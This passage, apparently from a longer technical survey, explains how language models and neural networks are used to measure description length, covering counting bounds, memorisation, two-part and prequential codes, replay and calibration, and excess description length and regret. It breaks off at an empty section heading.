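Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to beat standard compressors even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, and then encoded one gigabyte of each kind of data from sources outside the training set. With the parameters included, the best model compressed audio to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The small models also beat standard compressors on text and images, but only if their training data included that kind of data.

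Even these results depend on how much data is compressed. The largest model adds four percentage points to the rate on one gigabyte, but it would add 40 on 100 megabytes. A model with 500 million parameters takes up one gigabyte, so it could not compress a one-gigabyte dataset at all.

Large text models have not been as successful on other audio recordings. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on music, bird recordings and other audio. FLAC compressed better than the models in nearly every case, even without counting the size of their parameters. On one set of 8-bit bird recordings, FLAC reduced the data by a factor of about six and the language models by a factor of about four. The larger model often did worse than the smaller one.

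The input format may explain part of the disagreement about such data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the language models it tested compressed images or audio when these were given as special byte tokens instead of ordinary characters. Systems designed for images have done better. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) reports files 12.3–17.9% smaller than JPEG-XL's on two sets of high-resolution photographs. JPEG-XL was the best traditional image compressor in its tests.

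Raw rates on text have become very low. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured 80 models on 7,000 samples of newly published text from July 2026. The best model in the main comparison, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 6.00% over 14 categories, with 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on English fiction. These rates leave out the parameters, which would take about 63 gigabytes at 16 bits each, several hundred times the size of the test data. Leaving them out is reasonable here because the paper's purpose was to compare how well models predict text, not to bound the text's complexity.

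Compression contests usually count the program. The Hutter Prize for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia adds the size of the program to the size of the archive, which leaves little room for pretrained parameters. One submission, *cmix-obias*, includes just 23,002 bytes of them. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* instead limited the decompressor to one megabyte, enough for about 500,000 parameters at 16 bits. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, the top two entries on a related benchmark with the same Wikipedia text are variants of CMIX and NNCP. NNCP trains as it compresses, so the compressed file doesn't include its trained parameters.

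*Information Capacity* (2025) weighs compression against the computation a model needs. This measures the model's efficiency, but it doesn't give a description length, because a network that needs little computation can still have a large parameter file.

### What an uncharged model can prove

A codelength that excludes the size of the model can still rule out that a string came from fair coin tosses, provided that the model Q was fixed before anyone saw the string. This is because any code can shorten only a limited number of strings.

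1. A string has a codelength of n − k bits or less exactly when Q(x) is at least 2^−(n−k).
2. The probabilities of all n-bit strings under Q sum to at most 1, so at most 2^(n−k) strings can have a probability that high.
3. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A uniformly random one is therefore among them with probability at most 2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^−k.

This argument does not depend on the size of Q. If a 128-bit output string has a codelength of 60 bits, a uniformly random function would produce an output with a code that short with probability at most 2^−68, whether the predictor has ten parameters or 70 billion. Goldblum and colleagues give the corresponding bound for Kolmogorov complexity, which is that a uniformly random n-bit string x has K(x) ≤ n − k with probability at most 2^(1−k). The extra factor of two is there because they count all programs up to the given length.

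They applied this kind of test to a text dataset of Amazon reviews, using the file compressor bzip2. The compressed size, including the decompression program, was 393.2 megabytes. Uniformly random data would compress to that size or smaller with probability below 10^−1,292,913,987. This result rejects only the uniform distribution. When they shuffled the dataset, its compressed size rose to 836.7 megabytes.

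A rejection can have a simple explanation for short strings too. The function with eight ones among its 128 outputs took about 45 bits to encode with a predictor that always gave 0 a probability of 0.9. The counting bound rules out fair coin tosses for that string, but not tosses of a biased coin.

A frozen language model usually satisfies the condition on Q. If its developers released it before we drew random parameters for a seven-input network, they can't have adapted it to the resulting output string. Testing many strings requires a correction, because one of them may get a short code by luck. For 1,000 uniformly random strings, the probability that at least one saves k bits or more is at most 1,000 × 2^−k. To bring this bound below one in a million, we need a saving of 30 bits, compared with 20 for a single string.

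We have to count anything adapted to the output strings we are measuring. For example, if we trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters, as used by Rinberg and colleagues) on those strings, a receiver who already had the language model would still need the adapter. An adapter with a million 16-bit parameters would add 16 million bits. If the adapter was trained beforehand on other data, we can leave it out on the same terms as the rest of the model.

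### Memorised strings

The condition fails when the string was in the model's training data. Suppose a web page contains a table of coin tosses and a language model memorises it. The model then encodes the table in very few bits, although no short program prints it. Training adjusts the parameters to shorten the codes of the training texts, which stores information about those texts in the parameters. The memorised table therefore looks simple unless the code includes the parameters.

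Li and colleagues measured how codelengths change after a model's training data ends. They collected text from each month between 2017 and 2023, including news stories from the BBC's front page and successive versions of 500 Wikipedia articles. They compared LLaMA, most of whose training data ended in 2020, with Llama 2, whose data ran until September 2022. The two compressed BBC news about equally well until January 2020. LLaMA's compression then became much worse, while Llama 2's stayed steady until its cutoff and worsened after that.

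Llama 2's steady results in 2020 and 2021 make it unlikely that the news had become harder to predict. The decline after each cutoff reflects both the loss of memorised wording and the model's lack of facts about later events. Both effects make text from before the cutoff look simpler than later text of the same kind.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the newest text available for this reason. It also checked whether models had trained on the questions of standard benchmarks, by averaging the negative log probabilities of the 20% of tokens in each text that the model rated least likely. A low average means that even these tokens were fairly predictable, so the model has probably trained on the text. *Llamazip* (2025) likewise uses compression with a LLaMA model to detect training data. Such checks are less useful for output strings, because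 a string of 128 zeros contains no surprising tokens even if the model has not memorised it.

New data reduces the risk of memorisation, but new pages can repeat old text. Tan and colleagues point out that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test set. They removed near-duplicates from their samples, but this doesn't remove passages that also appear in a model's training data.

For Boolean functions, memorisation is mainly a risk with simple strings. A uniformly random 128-bit string has almost certainly never appeared on any web page, but the outputs of the parity function in binary order are the first 128 terms of the Thue–Morse sequence, which is easy to find online. A language model may encode this string in few bits because it has memorised the digits, without detecting the rule. The short codelength happens to be right because the string is simple. But the model could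 wrongly rank an equally simple function that nobody has written about as more complex, even if both strings were newly computed.

### Shorter codes for the parameters

The uniform charge of 16 bits per parameter is only one possible code. It gives every setting of the parameters the same probability, so a network that computes a simple function costs exactly as much as a network of the same size that computes a complicated one. A two-part code can use a different distribution over the parameters, called a prior. If α is the prior and h is a setting of the parameters, the codelength of labels Y given inputs X is

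L = −log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y | X, h)

Shaw and colleagues ask which priors make this total as short as possible for every dataset. Under an ideal prior, each computable function f would have at least one parameter setting that computes it and has a codelength of K(f) plus a constant. They prove that transformers can approach this ideal as the limits on their running time and memory increase. In their construction, a fixed set of parameters makes the transformer act as an interpreter, and others contain the program it runs. The interpreter takes a constant number of bits, so the total grows only with the length of the program, but for a small function that constant could be larger than the rest of the total.

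They also built a version that ordinary training methods can optimise. It encodes a range of acceptable values for each parameter instead of one exact value, so a parameter that can vary a lot without changing the predictions takes few bits. The code is also shorter when the parameters cluster around a few shared values.

They tested this code on parity, this time for sequences of varying length. A transformer with parameters set by hand needed about 870 bits to encode them and classified every test sequence correctly, including sequences longer than those in the training set. When they trained the same kind of transformer from random parameters to minimise the codelength, it needed about 2.8 million bits. It fitted all the training examples but classified only 60.4% of the longer sequences correctly. The code gives the simple solution a short codelength, but the training method failed to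 find that solution. A long parameter code may therefore result from a poor search rather than a complicated function.

Goldblum and colleagues obtained short enough codes by letting the parameters change during training only along 250 to 2,000 random directions. A receiver with the same random seed can reproduce the directions, so the sender has to encode only how far the parameters moved along each. With the parameters and the decompression code included, these networks compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, to well below the length of the uniform code. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits under the uniform code, while the movements along 2,000 directions take at most 32,000 bits at 16 bits each.

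Such codes can make a two-part description worthwhile for a dataset of that size, but not for a single output string. For a 128-bit string, the entire description of the predictor would have to be shorter than 128 bits just to match the length of sending the string directly. Prequential coding avoids sending trained parameters.

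## Computing a prequential codelength

Prequential coding transmits the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The receiver repeats the sender's training on the labels it has decoded so far and arrives at the same parameters, so the sender doesn't need to transmit them. At the end, the receiver has the labels and the final network.

The idea is older than deep learning. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, credit it to two papers from 1984. The statistician Philip Dawid called it the prequential approach to statistics, and Jorma Rissanen described it as a form of minimum description length (MDL), the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied it to deep networks by encoding the labels in blocks:

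1. Fix the order of the data, the block boundaries, the network's architecture, the training procedure and a random seed.
2. Encode the labels in the first block with the uniform code, which takes log2 C bits per label if there are C classes.
3. Train the network on all the labels encoded so far.
4. Use this network to predict every label in the next block, and add up −log2 of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels.
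5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no labels are left.

If the first block has t labels and there are S blocks, the prequential codelength is

L = t log2 C + B2 + B3 + … + BS

where Bs is the sum of −log2 Q(label | input) over block s, and Q is the network trained on blocks 1 to s − 1.

In step 1, the sender and receiver have to agree on everything that affects training, including the initial parameters, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), its settings and when to stop. They also share a seed so that the random choices in training are the same on both sides. A real receiver would also have to round numbers exactly as the sender does, as it would with a frozen language model. But to measure a codelength, we only have to run the sender's half once.

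*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this codelength depends on the learning algorithm but contains no explicit penalty for the model's complexity. The same architecture can therefore have a short codelength under one training method and a long one under another.

### Three counting predictors

The calculation is easy to do by hand if a simple counting rule replaces the network. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a symbol as

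(its count so far + 1) / (total count so far + 2)

Without the added 1 and 2, the first prediction would be 0/0, and any symbol that had not yet occurred would have probability zero and an infinite codelength. As van Erven and colleagues note, the rule gives the same predictions as a Bayesian who initially considers every proportion of ones equally likely.

For example, the function that always returns 0 has an output string of 128 zeros. The predicted probabilities of the correct symbols are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 128/129. Each numerator after the first cancels with the denominator before it, so the product is 1/129 and the codelength is log2 129, or about 7.0 bits. The first symbol takes 1 bit, the tenth takes 0.14 bits and the last takes 0.01 bits.

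The function that copies its first input outputs 64 zeros and then 64 ones. After the zeros, the rule gives the first 1 a probability of only 1/66, so encoding it takes 6.0 bits, and each later 1 also takes more than one bit. The total is 131.2 bits. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the total for this predictor, because a string of n symbols with k ones always takes log2(n + 1) plus log2 of the number of ways to arrange them. The parity function also outputs 64 ones, so it takes 131.2 bits as well.

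A slightly better predictor counts transitions. It keeps one pair of counts for the symbols that followed a 0 and another for those that followed a 1, and applies Laplace's rule to the pair for the preceding symbol. The first symbol has no predecessor and takes one bit. The constant function now takes 8.0 bits. Copying the first input takes 19.0 bits, since only one of the 127 transitions changes the symbol. Parity in binary order takes about 123 bits, which is five fewer than the uniform code, and up to 3% of random strings would compress as much.

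Parity is not complex. A third predictor can learn it by looking up an earlier output before predicting each new one. It replaces the leading 1 in the current input with 0 and looks up the output for the resulting input. (For 0010110 this is the output for 0000110, which the receiver has already decoded because we count upwards.) It then applies Laplace's rule to how often the two outputs have agreed so far. Under parity they never agree, so this predictor learns the rule almost at once.

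| Predictor | Constant | Copy the first input | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts symbols | 7.0 bits | 131.2 bits | 131.2 bits |
| Counts transitions | 8.0 bits | 19.0 bits | 122.8 bits |
| Compares with an earlier output | 8.0 bits | 131.2 bits | 8.0 bits |

Each of the three functions has a very short program, but the second and third predictors rank copying and parity in opposite orders. The regularities that can shorten the code depend on the predictor. If we had fixed this list of three predictors beforehand, we could encode each string with the best of them and add 1.6 bits to identify it. The constant function would then take 8.6 bits, copying 20.6 and parity 9.6.

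A neural network can learn many more kinds of regularity than any of these rules can, but nobody can list them. Its architecture and training method determine which regularities it learns and how many examples it needs for each.

### Codelengths for image labels

Blier and Ollivier computed codelengths for the training labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Both datasets have ten classes, so the uniform code takes 3.32 bits per label. The table gives their results in thousands of bits (kbits). For the three codes that send parameters directly, they counted only the bits for the parameters, so the true totals would be higher.

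| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Two-part, random directions | more than 9.28 | more than 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Before 2018 it was reasonable to suspect that networks with millions of parameters could not compress their training labels at all once somebody counted the parameters. These results ruled that out. As a strict upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, the figures are still too low, because they leave out the program that does the training. But even if a training script of five kilobytes added 40 kbits, the total for CIFAR-10 would be about half of the uniform code. (This treats the standard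 software library as part of the programming language.)

The two-part codes do badly because they send the parameters far more precisely than the labels require. Compression methods designed to fit networks onto mobile phones shorten the code for the parameters, but not by nearly enough. Restricting training to a limited number of random directions, as Goldblum and colleagues also did, makes the code for the parameters shorter than the uniform code, but the networks for those two entries reached only 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

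A variational code avoids excess precision by sending the parameters only approximately. Sender and receiver agree on a prior α over parameter settings. The sender then finds a second distribution β, concentrated on settings that predict the labels well. The codelength is

L = KL(β‖α) + the average of −log2 p(Y | X, h) over settings h drawn from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log2 β(h)/α(h) over the same draws. It is small if β is broad, which is possible when many settings work about equally well. For example, if the prior for one parameter is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and β has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the parameter takes 2.6 bits instead of 32. The code reaches this length with a trick known as bits-back. The sender picks h at random from β, using other data that it wants to transmit anyway as the source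 of randomness. Once the receiver has h and the labels, it can work out β and recover that data, so the bits used to choose h also transmit the other data.

Variational training minimises this total, so it was surprising that the prequential code was half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier left the reason open. The optimisation may stop at a poor β, or the distributions they used, in which every parameter varies independently, may be a bad approximation to the set of good settings. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because several priors gave similar results. The networks with the best variational codelengths were also small, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the network that gave the prequential result.

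Classical theory would not have predicted such a large gap. For a well-behaved model with d parameters and n data points, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all exceed the data's codelength under the best-fitting parameters by about (d/2) log2 n bits, up to a constant. The symbol-counting predictor has one parameter, so the formula gives an excess of 3.5 bits on 128 symbols, close to the actual excess of 3.2 bits on a balanced string. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the formula gives 7.8 million bits, 47 times the uniform code. Deep networks don't meet the formula's assumptions, partly because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how long the code will be.

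### Random labels

Prequential coding can't compress completely random labels, even though deep networks can fit them. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks reach 100% training accuracy on such labels. But step 4 scores each label before the network trains on it, and earlier random labels contain no information about later ones.

A uniformly random label from C classes has an expected codelength of at least log2 C bits, whatever probabilities the predictor gives. A confident predictor has a longer expected codelength. For example, if a network has memorised its random training labels and gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, a new random label takes 6.0 bits on average, compared with 3.3 bits under a uniform prediction.

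Other codes can't compress random labels either. The counting argument for random strings applies to them too, and Blier and Ollivier prove that it holds even if the code depends on the images. They also trained a small network on MNIST with the variational code as its objective. With the true labels, the codelength fell well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the parameters. With random labels, it settled at the uniform codelength, and the parameters contained no information.

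### The catch-up phenomenon

A large network often overfits when it has only a few dozen examples, and its confident mistakes then make it use more bits than the uniform code on the first blocks. Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples. Its cumulative codelength fell below the uniform code's only after 5,000, because it first had to offset the extra bits it had used on the early labels.

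Van Erven and colleagues named this the catch-up phenomenon and illustrated it with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a predictor that uses only the previous character with one that uses the previous two. The second has many more counts to learn, and after 100,000 characters its total codelength was about 40,000 bits longer. It predicted better from then on, but its total didn't match the first predictor's until about 310,000 characters.

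The usual Bayesian way to combine two predictors is to average their predictions, weighting each by how well it has encoded the text so far. The average's codelength is guaranteed to be close to the shorter of the two predictors' totals. But between 100,000 and 310,000 characters, the simpler predictor still has the shorter total, so the average keeps giving it most of the weight even though the other now predicts better.

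Switching between the predictors solves this problem. If the sender uses the first predictor for 100,000 characters and the second afterwards, the code is about 40,000 bits shorter than with either predictor alone at the point where their total codelengths are equal. The receiver has to know when to switch, but this takes few bits to send. One scheme, which *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses, gives a switch at position t the probability 1/(t(t + 1)). A switch at position 100,000 then takes 33 bits, plus a few more for the number of switches and the choice of predictor. Switching is much less attractive on a 128-bit output string, since a switch halfway through already takes 12 bits.

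On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier switched between the uniform code, a small network and a large network trained in two different ways, using whichever was best for each block. This reduced the codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. On MNIST, switching only reduced it from 4.10 to 4.05 kbits. A simpler version, which gave 34.9 kbits on CIFAR-10, uses a single network but varies the length of its training. The sender trains the network on the labels so far, checks after each pass how well it would encode the next block, and tells the receiver how many passes to use. The sender bases this choice on labels that the receiver doesn't have yet, so the choice has to be part of the code. With up to ten passes and 13 blocks, this adds fewer than 50 bits.

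The bits lost at the beginning can distinguish models that end up equally accurate. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) made 100,000 colour images, each with a red, a green and a blue MNIST digit superimposed, and labelled each image with its red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone, one on red and green, and one on all three. Test results gave no clear reason to prefer any of them, but the prequential codelength of the red-only network was about 430 bits shorter, mainly because the other two needed roughly the first 2,000 examples to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits.

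Prequential coding penalizes slow learning, but extra parameters don't always slow learning. On CIFAR-100, narrower versions of a network had longer codes throughout the sequence. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network beat shallower ones of the same family from the beginning.

### Block sizes

Retraining after every label would require about 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels, which took only 13 runs. One pass over all 13 training sets covers 81,910 images, less than twice the size of the dataset. However, the network isn't updated while it encodes the block of labels between one retraining and the next. For example, the network trained on 20,480 labels encodes the next 20,480, and the last of these would have taken fewer bits with a network trained on twice as much data. Large blocks therefore make the codelength longer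 than it would be with more frequent retraining.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used up to 40 blocks, so each training set was only about 15% larger than the one before. They needed codelengths for hundreds of networks to subtract the final network's loss from each. To save time, they started each training run from the previous run's parameters. A single run on CIFAR-100 still typically took 8 to 16 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

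Training from random parameters every time takes even more compute. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using a network with two hidden layers that sorted small images of digits into two classes. They kept the task this simple because they considered the compute required "extreme". Results on small training sets also vary a lot from run to run, so they averaged ten runs with different random subsets and seeds for sets of up to 500 examples, and three runs for larger sets. Such an average estimates the typical codelength of data from that source, not the codelength of any particular string.

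For very large datasets, another method needs much less compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calculates the codelength from the loss curve of an existing training run. Training software normally computes the loss on each batch before it updates the parameters with that batch, so the sum of the losses is already a prequential codelength. This is valid only for the first pass through the data, because in a second pass the network has already trained on every label, and the loss no longer measures the information that a receiver without the labels would need.

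### Data order

The order of the data affects a network that receives the inputs differently from a language model that reads an output string. Suppose the function copies its first input, the inputs are in binary order, and the network trains on the first 64 outputs before encoding the other 64. Every training example has 0 as its first input and 0 as its output. These examples don't show that the output depends on the first input, so the network may well predict 0 for everything. If it gives 0 a probability of 0.99, encoding the other 64 outputs, which are all 1, takes 425 bits. A uniform code needs only 128 bits for the whole string.

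Shuffling the inputs solves this problem. A random order makes an output string look like noise to a language model, but a network that receives each input along with its output can still learn the rule. The order also takes few bits to describe, because the receiver can reproduce the shuffle from the shared seed. For datasets without a natural order, Bornschein and colleagues likewise shuffled the examples once and kept the order fixed. Reporting how much the codelength varies across several shuffles is more informative than reporting only the shortest codelength.

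Repeated examples distort a prequential codelength less than they distort an ordinary test score. Bornschein and colleagues describe a collection that contains at least three copies of every photograph. If we set aside a random tenth as a test set, nearly every test image has a copy in the training set, so a model that only memorises appears almost perfect. Under a prequential code, the same model needs many bits for the first copy of each photograph and saves bits only on later copies, which is legitimate because the repetition is part of the dataset.

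### Tuning

The codelength also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Bornschein and colleagues ran up to 250 experiments with random settings for each method and reported the best result. Telling the receiver which of the 250 settings to use takes only eight bits, but running the experiments takes a lot of computation. A comparison between two datasets or functions is unfair if one received more tuning.

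A setting adds nothing to the codelength if the training procedure chooses it using labels the receiver already has, because the receiver can make the same choice. For example, the sender and receiver can both hold out a tenth of the decoded labels and stop training when predictions on those labels stop improving.

### Replay and calibration

Bornschein and colleagues avoid separate training runs by going through the data once, in small batches. Their method encodes each batch with the current network, takes one training step on it, and then takes more steps on examples from earlier in the sequence. These extra steps, called replay, let the network train on old data many times without using any label before it has been encoded.

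Replay normally requires random access to all earlier examples, which is slow when the dataset is too large for the computer's memory. In most experiments, the researchers instead kept 25 to 100 pointers into the sequence, each reading forward from its own position on disk. At step t, each pointer jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to be replayed. The codes were noticeably longer when the researchers instead replayed from a limited number of old examples kept in memory.

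They also corrected the network's confidence during training using forward calibration, which multiplies the network's raw scores by a single adjustable number before turning them into probabilities. A number below 1 makes every prediction more cautious. The method encodes each new batch, uses it to adjust this number, and only then trains the network on it, so the adjustment always relies on labels that the network has not yet fitted. This takes almost no extra computation.

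Their paper reports codelengths in natural units, which we multiply by 1.44 to get bits. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the basic replay method needed 46.7 kbits. Adding forward calibration reduced this to 45.9, and adding label smoothing instead, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced it to 46.3. Weight standardisation, which rescales the parameters in each filter of the network, reduced it to 38.1, and all three together gave 33.6. Most of the gain therefore came from weight standardisation, which changes the architecture. Calibration mattered more on time-ordered data, where the best level of confidence can shift.

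The best codelengths in their wider search were 3.0 kbits for MNIST and 31.9 for CIFAR-10. They compare these with the 4.10 and 45.3 kbits that Blier and Ollivier obtained without switching, an improvement of about 30% on CIFAR-10. The improvement is only 8% over the 34.6 kbits that Blier and Ollivier reached by switching. On ImageNet the codelength fell from 4.8 million bits in earlier work to 2.8 million. The best CIFAR-10 run took about as much computation as ordinary training of the same network, so a prequential codelength no longer has to take many times as much computation as a test score.

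Retraining from scratch still gave shorter codes than replay in one case, on CIFAR-100 with the largest computing budgets. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the warm-start problem, in which a network that trains first on part of the data and then on all of it generalises less well than one that trains on everything from the beginning. The final networks also did worse on CIFAR-100 after replay. One type, for example, misclassified 32.0% of test images, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training. Yang and colleagues also continue training from earlier parameters, which could lengthen their codes for the same reason. On ImageNet, too much replay made the results worse.

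A later method combines replay with a transformer that receives recent examples as context. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki tested it in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) by predicting where each of 37 million photographs was taken, with the photographs in chronological order. The transformer received the last 512 photographs and their locations as context, while training continued to update its parameters. It predicted 67–70% of the locations correctly, compared with 37–38% for the earlier replay method. Its accuracy was 19% without recent examples, and 18% with the recent locations but no images. The gain depends on photographs taken close together in time often coming from the same place. Neighbouring examples have no such connection in shuffled data, such as the outputs of a Boolean function in random order, so we should not expect an improvement of that size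 there.

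## Separating what a network learned from noise in the data

A prequential codelength includes the bits for labels that no amount of training could make predictable. A dataset of coin tosses can therefore have the same codelength as one with a reliable but complicated rule that the network needs many examples to learn. To estimate how complex the learned function is, we have to separate the bits due to noise from the rest.

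Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, write the expected codelength of a series of training batches as two sums:

expected codelength = Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P\* ‖ P_t)]

H(X_t) is the entropy of batch t, the average number of bits needed to encode the batch under the true probabilities P\*. P_t is the network just before it trains on that batch, and the divergence KL(P\* ‖ P_t) is the average number of extra bits needed when predicting with P_t instead of P\*. The first sum is noise, and it keeps growing after the network has learned everything it can. The second sum grows more slowly as the network improves. Nobody knows P\* for real data, so researchers use the final network's loss (its average number of bits per label) in place of the entropy.

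### The area above the final loss

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 labels from ten classes, and we encode them in five blocks of 1,000. The blocks take 3.3, 2.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0 bits per label, for a total of 8,800 bits. If we plot bits per label against the number of labels encoded, the codelength is the area under this learning curve. A horizontal line at the final network's loss divides the area in two. The part below the line is the number of bits it would take to encode all the labels with the final network, and the part above it estimates how much the network learned.

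The result depends on which loss we use to set the line. If we use the final network's loss on held-out data, and that is 1.0 bits, the part below the line is 5,000 bits and 3,800 remain, 2,300 of them from the first block. The network's loss on its training labels might be only 0.1 bits, because it has gone through them many times. With the line at 0.1, 8,300 bits remain.

The difference of 4,500 bits is the gap between the two losses, 0.9 bits, times 5,000 labels. It comes from information about individual training labels, which helps the network predict those labels but not new ones. Whether to count it depends on whether we want to know everything that training stored in the network or only the part that carries over to new data. The definitions in use make different choices:

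| Measure | Loss subtracted for each label | Bits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | Final network's loss on the training labels | 8,300 |
| Excess description length | Final network's loss on held-out data | 3,800 |
| Surplus description length | Lowest loss that any network of this kind could reach (say 0.8) | 4,800 |

Whitney and colleagues introduced surplus description length in 2021. It also counts structure that the final network has not yet learned, but counting all of that structure requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which is usually unknown.

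### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the held-out loss because its subject is how much of what a model learns in fine-tuning applies to new examples. For n labels, the definition is

EDL = L_preq − n × (final held-out loss)

The paper proves that this quantity is never negative on average if the training and held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution and no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Each label's codelength comes from an earlier version of the network that had not yet trained on that label. Since training never increases the expected loss, that version's expected loss is at least as high as the final network's.

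Overfitting violates the second assumption. Suppose we keep training the network in the example until its training loss falls to 0.01 bits and its held-out loss rises to 1.9 bits. The excess description length falls to −700 bits, because the final network predicts new labels worse than the earlier networks did on average. The regret rises to 8,750 bits, because the network has memorised more.

Excess description length and regret differ most on random labels. With ten classes, 5,000 random labels take about 16,600 bits to encode if the network always gives every class the same probability, and the excess description length is zero. According to the paper, its expected value is zero even if the network memorises the labels, because memorising leaves the held-out loss at 3.3 bits. That is not true if the network also becomes confident about new inputs, because its held-out loss is then higher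 and the excess description length can be negative. In either case, the measure detects nothing that generalises. The regret of a network that has memorised all 5,000 labels is at least about 16,600 bits on average, so a large regret can come entirely from noise.

Any such area measures only what training adds to the initial network. A pretrained language model may need only a few examples to identify which of the tasks it can already do is intended, in which case the area is small however complicated the task. The paper uses this to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one, and previews results from a companion study of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only a small set of parameters worked worse once the excess description length exceeded 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable parameter for existing abilities, or about 1 bit for new ones. Teaching a skill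 such as multiplication beforehand lowered the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100.

The first few examples may also mainly teach the model the format of the answers. The paper therefore recommends scoring only the answer itself.

### What the regret bounds

Yang and colleagues subtract the training loss. If X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the final parameters, the regret is

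R = L_preq − (−log2 Qθ(Y | X))

They assume that R is never negative, since a network trained on all the labels should fit them at least as well as earlier networks predicted them. Blier and Ollivier had already argued informally that the codelength must contain a description of the network, because the receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the labels. But every bit of the code encodes a label, so it was unclear what kind of description this was.

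In Yang and colleagues' theorem, the "description length" of a network's parameters θ is −log2 T(θ | X), the number of bits needed for θ in a code designed for the distribution T(θ | X). This is the distribution of trained parameters we would get if we kept the inputs X fixed, repeatedly drew new labels from the process that generates them, and retrained the network each time.

The theorem also needs a condition:

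Qθ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ)

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability that the labels were Y, given the inputs and the fact that training ended at θ. If the condition holds and training is deterministic, then

E[R] ≥ E[−log2 T(θ | X)] + E[KL(P(· | X) ‖ Q_preq(· | X))]

where P is the true distribution of the labels and Q_preq is the distribution that the prequential code uses. In words, the expected regret is at least the average number of bits needed to send the parameters to someone who knows the inputs, the training algorithm and how labels arise, but not the labels themselves. The proof has three steps:

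1. The regret equals log2 of Qθ(Y | X) / Q_preq(Y | X).
2. By the condition, replacing Qθ(Y | X) with T(Y | X, θ) cannot make this larger.
3. By Bayes' rule, T(Y | X, θ) equals P(Y | X) / T(θ | X) when training is deterministic. Substituting this and averaging over datasets gives the theorem.

If training involves random choices, the first term on the right becomes the mutual information between the labels and the parameters, given the inputs. The receiver can recover the random choices afterwards, as in the bits-back trick, so that term doesn't include them.

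In the example, a training loss of 0.1 bits per label gives the 5,000 labels a joint probability of 2^−500. The condition requires the actual labels to have a probability of at most 2^−500 even for someone who knows the inputs and the trained parameters. The condition fails if the network fits the labels badly, or if its parameters almost completely identify the labels. Nobody can check it for a real network, because T has no known formula.

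We can learn little from the theorem about the complexity of the learned function. For example, if the labels are the outputs of a seven-input Boolean function, the inputs fully determine them. Drawing the labels again gives the same labels, so deterministic training always ends at the same parameters. Their description length under T is zero, however complicated the function is. The condition also fails unless the training loss is exactly zero, because the right side is now 1. More generally, this description length can't exceed the randomness in the labels, so it measures how strongly the final parameters depend on chance in the labels, which is very different from the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

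Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the number of test errors, but for deterministic training it never excludes any number of errors. The proof uses a description that specifies which examples are in the training set and gives every possible split equal probability. It can exclude an outcome only if that outcome is less probable under a random split than this description is. Even a split that puts only misclassified examples in the test set is at least as probable as the description, so the bound is always consistent with the network getting every test example wrong.

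### The regret and the generalization gap

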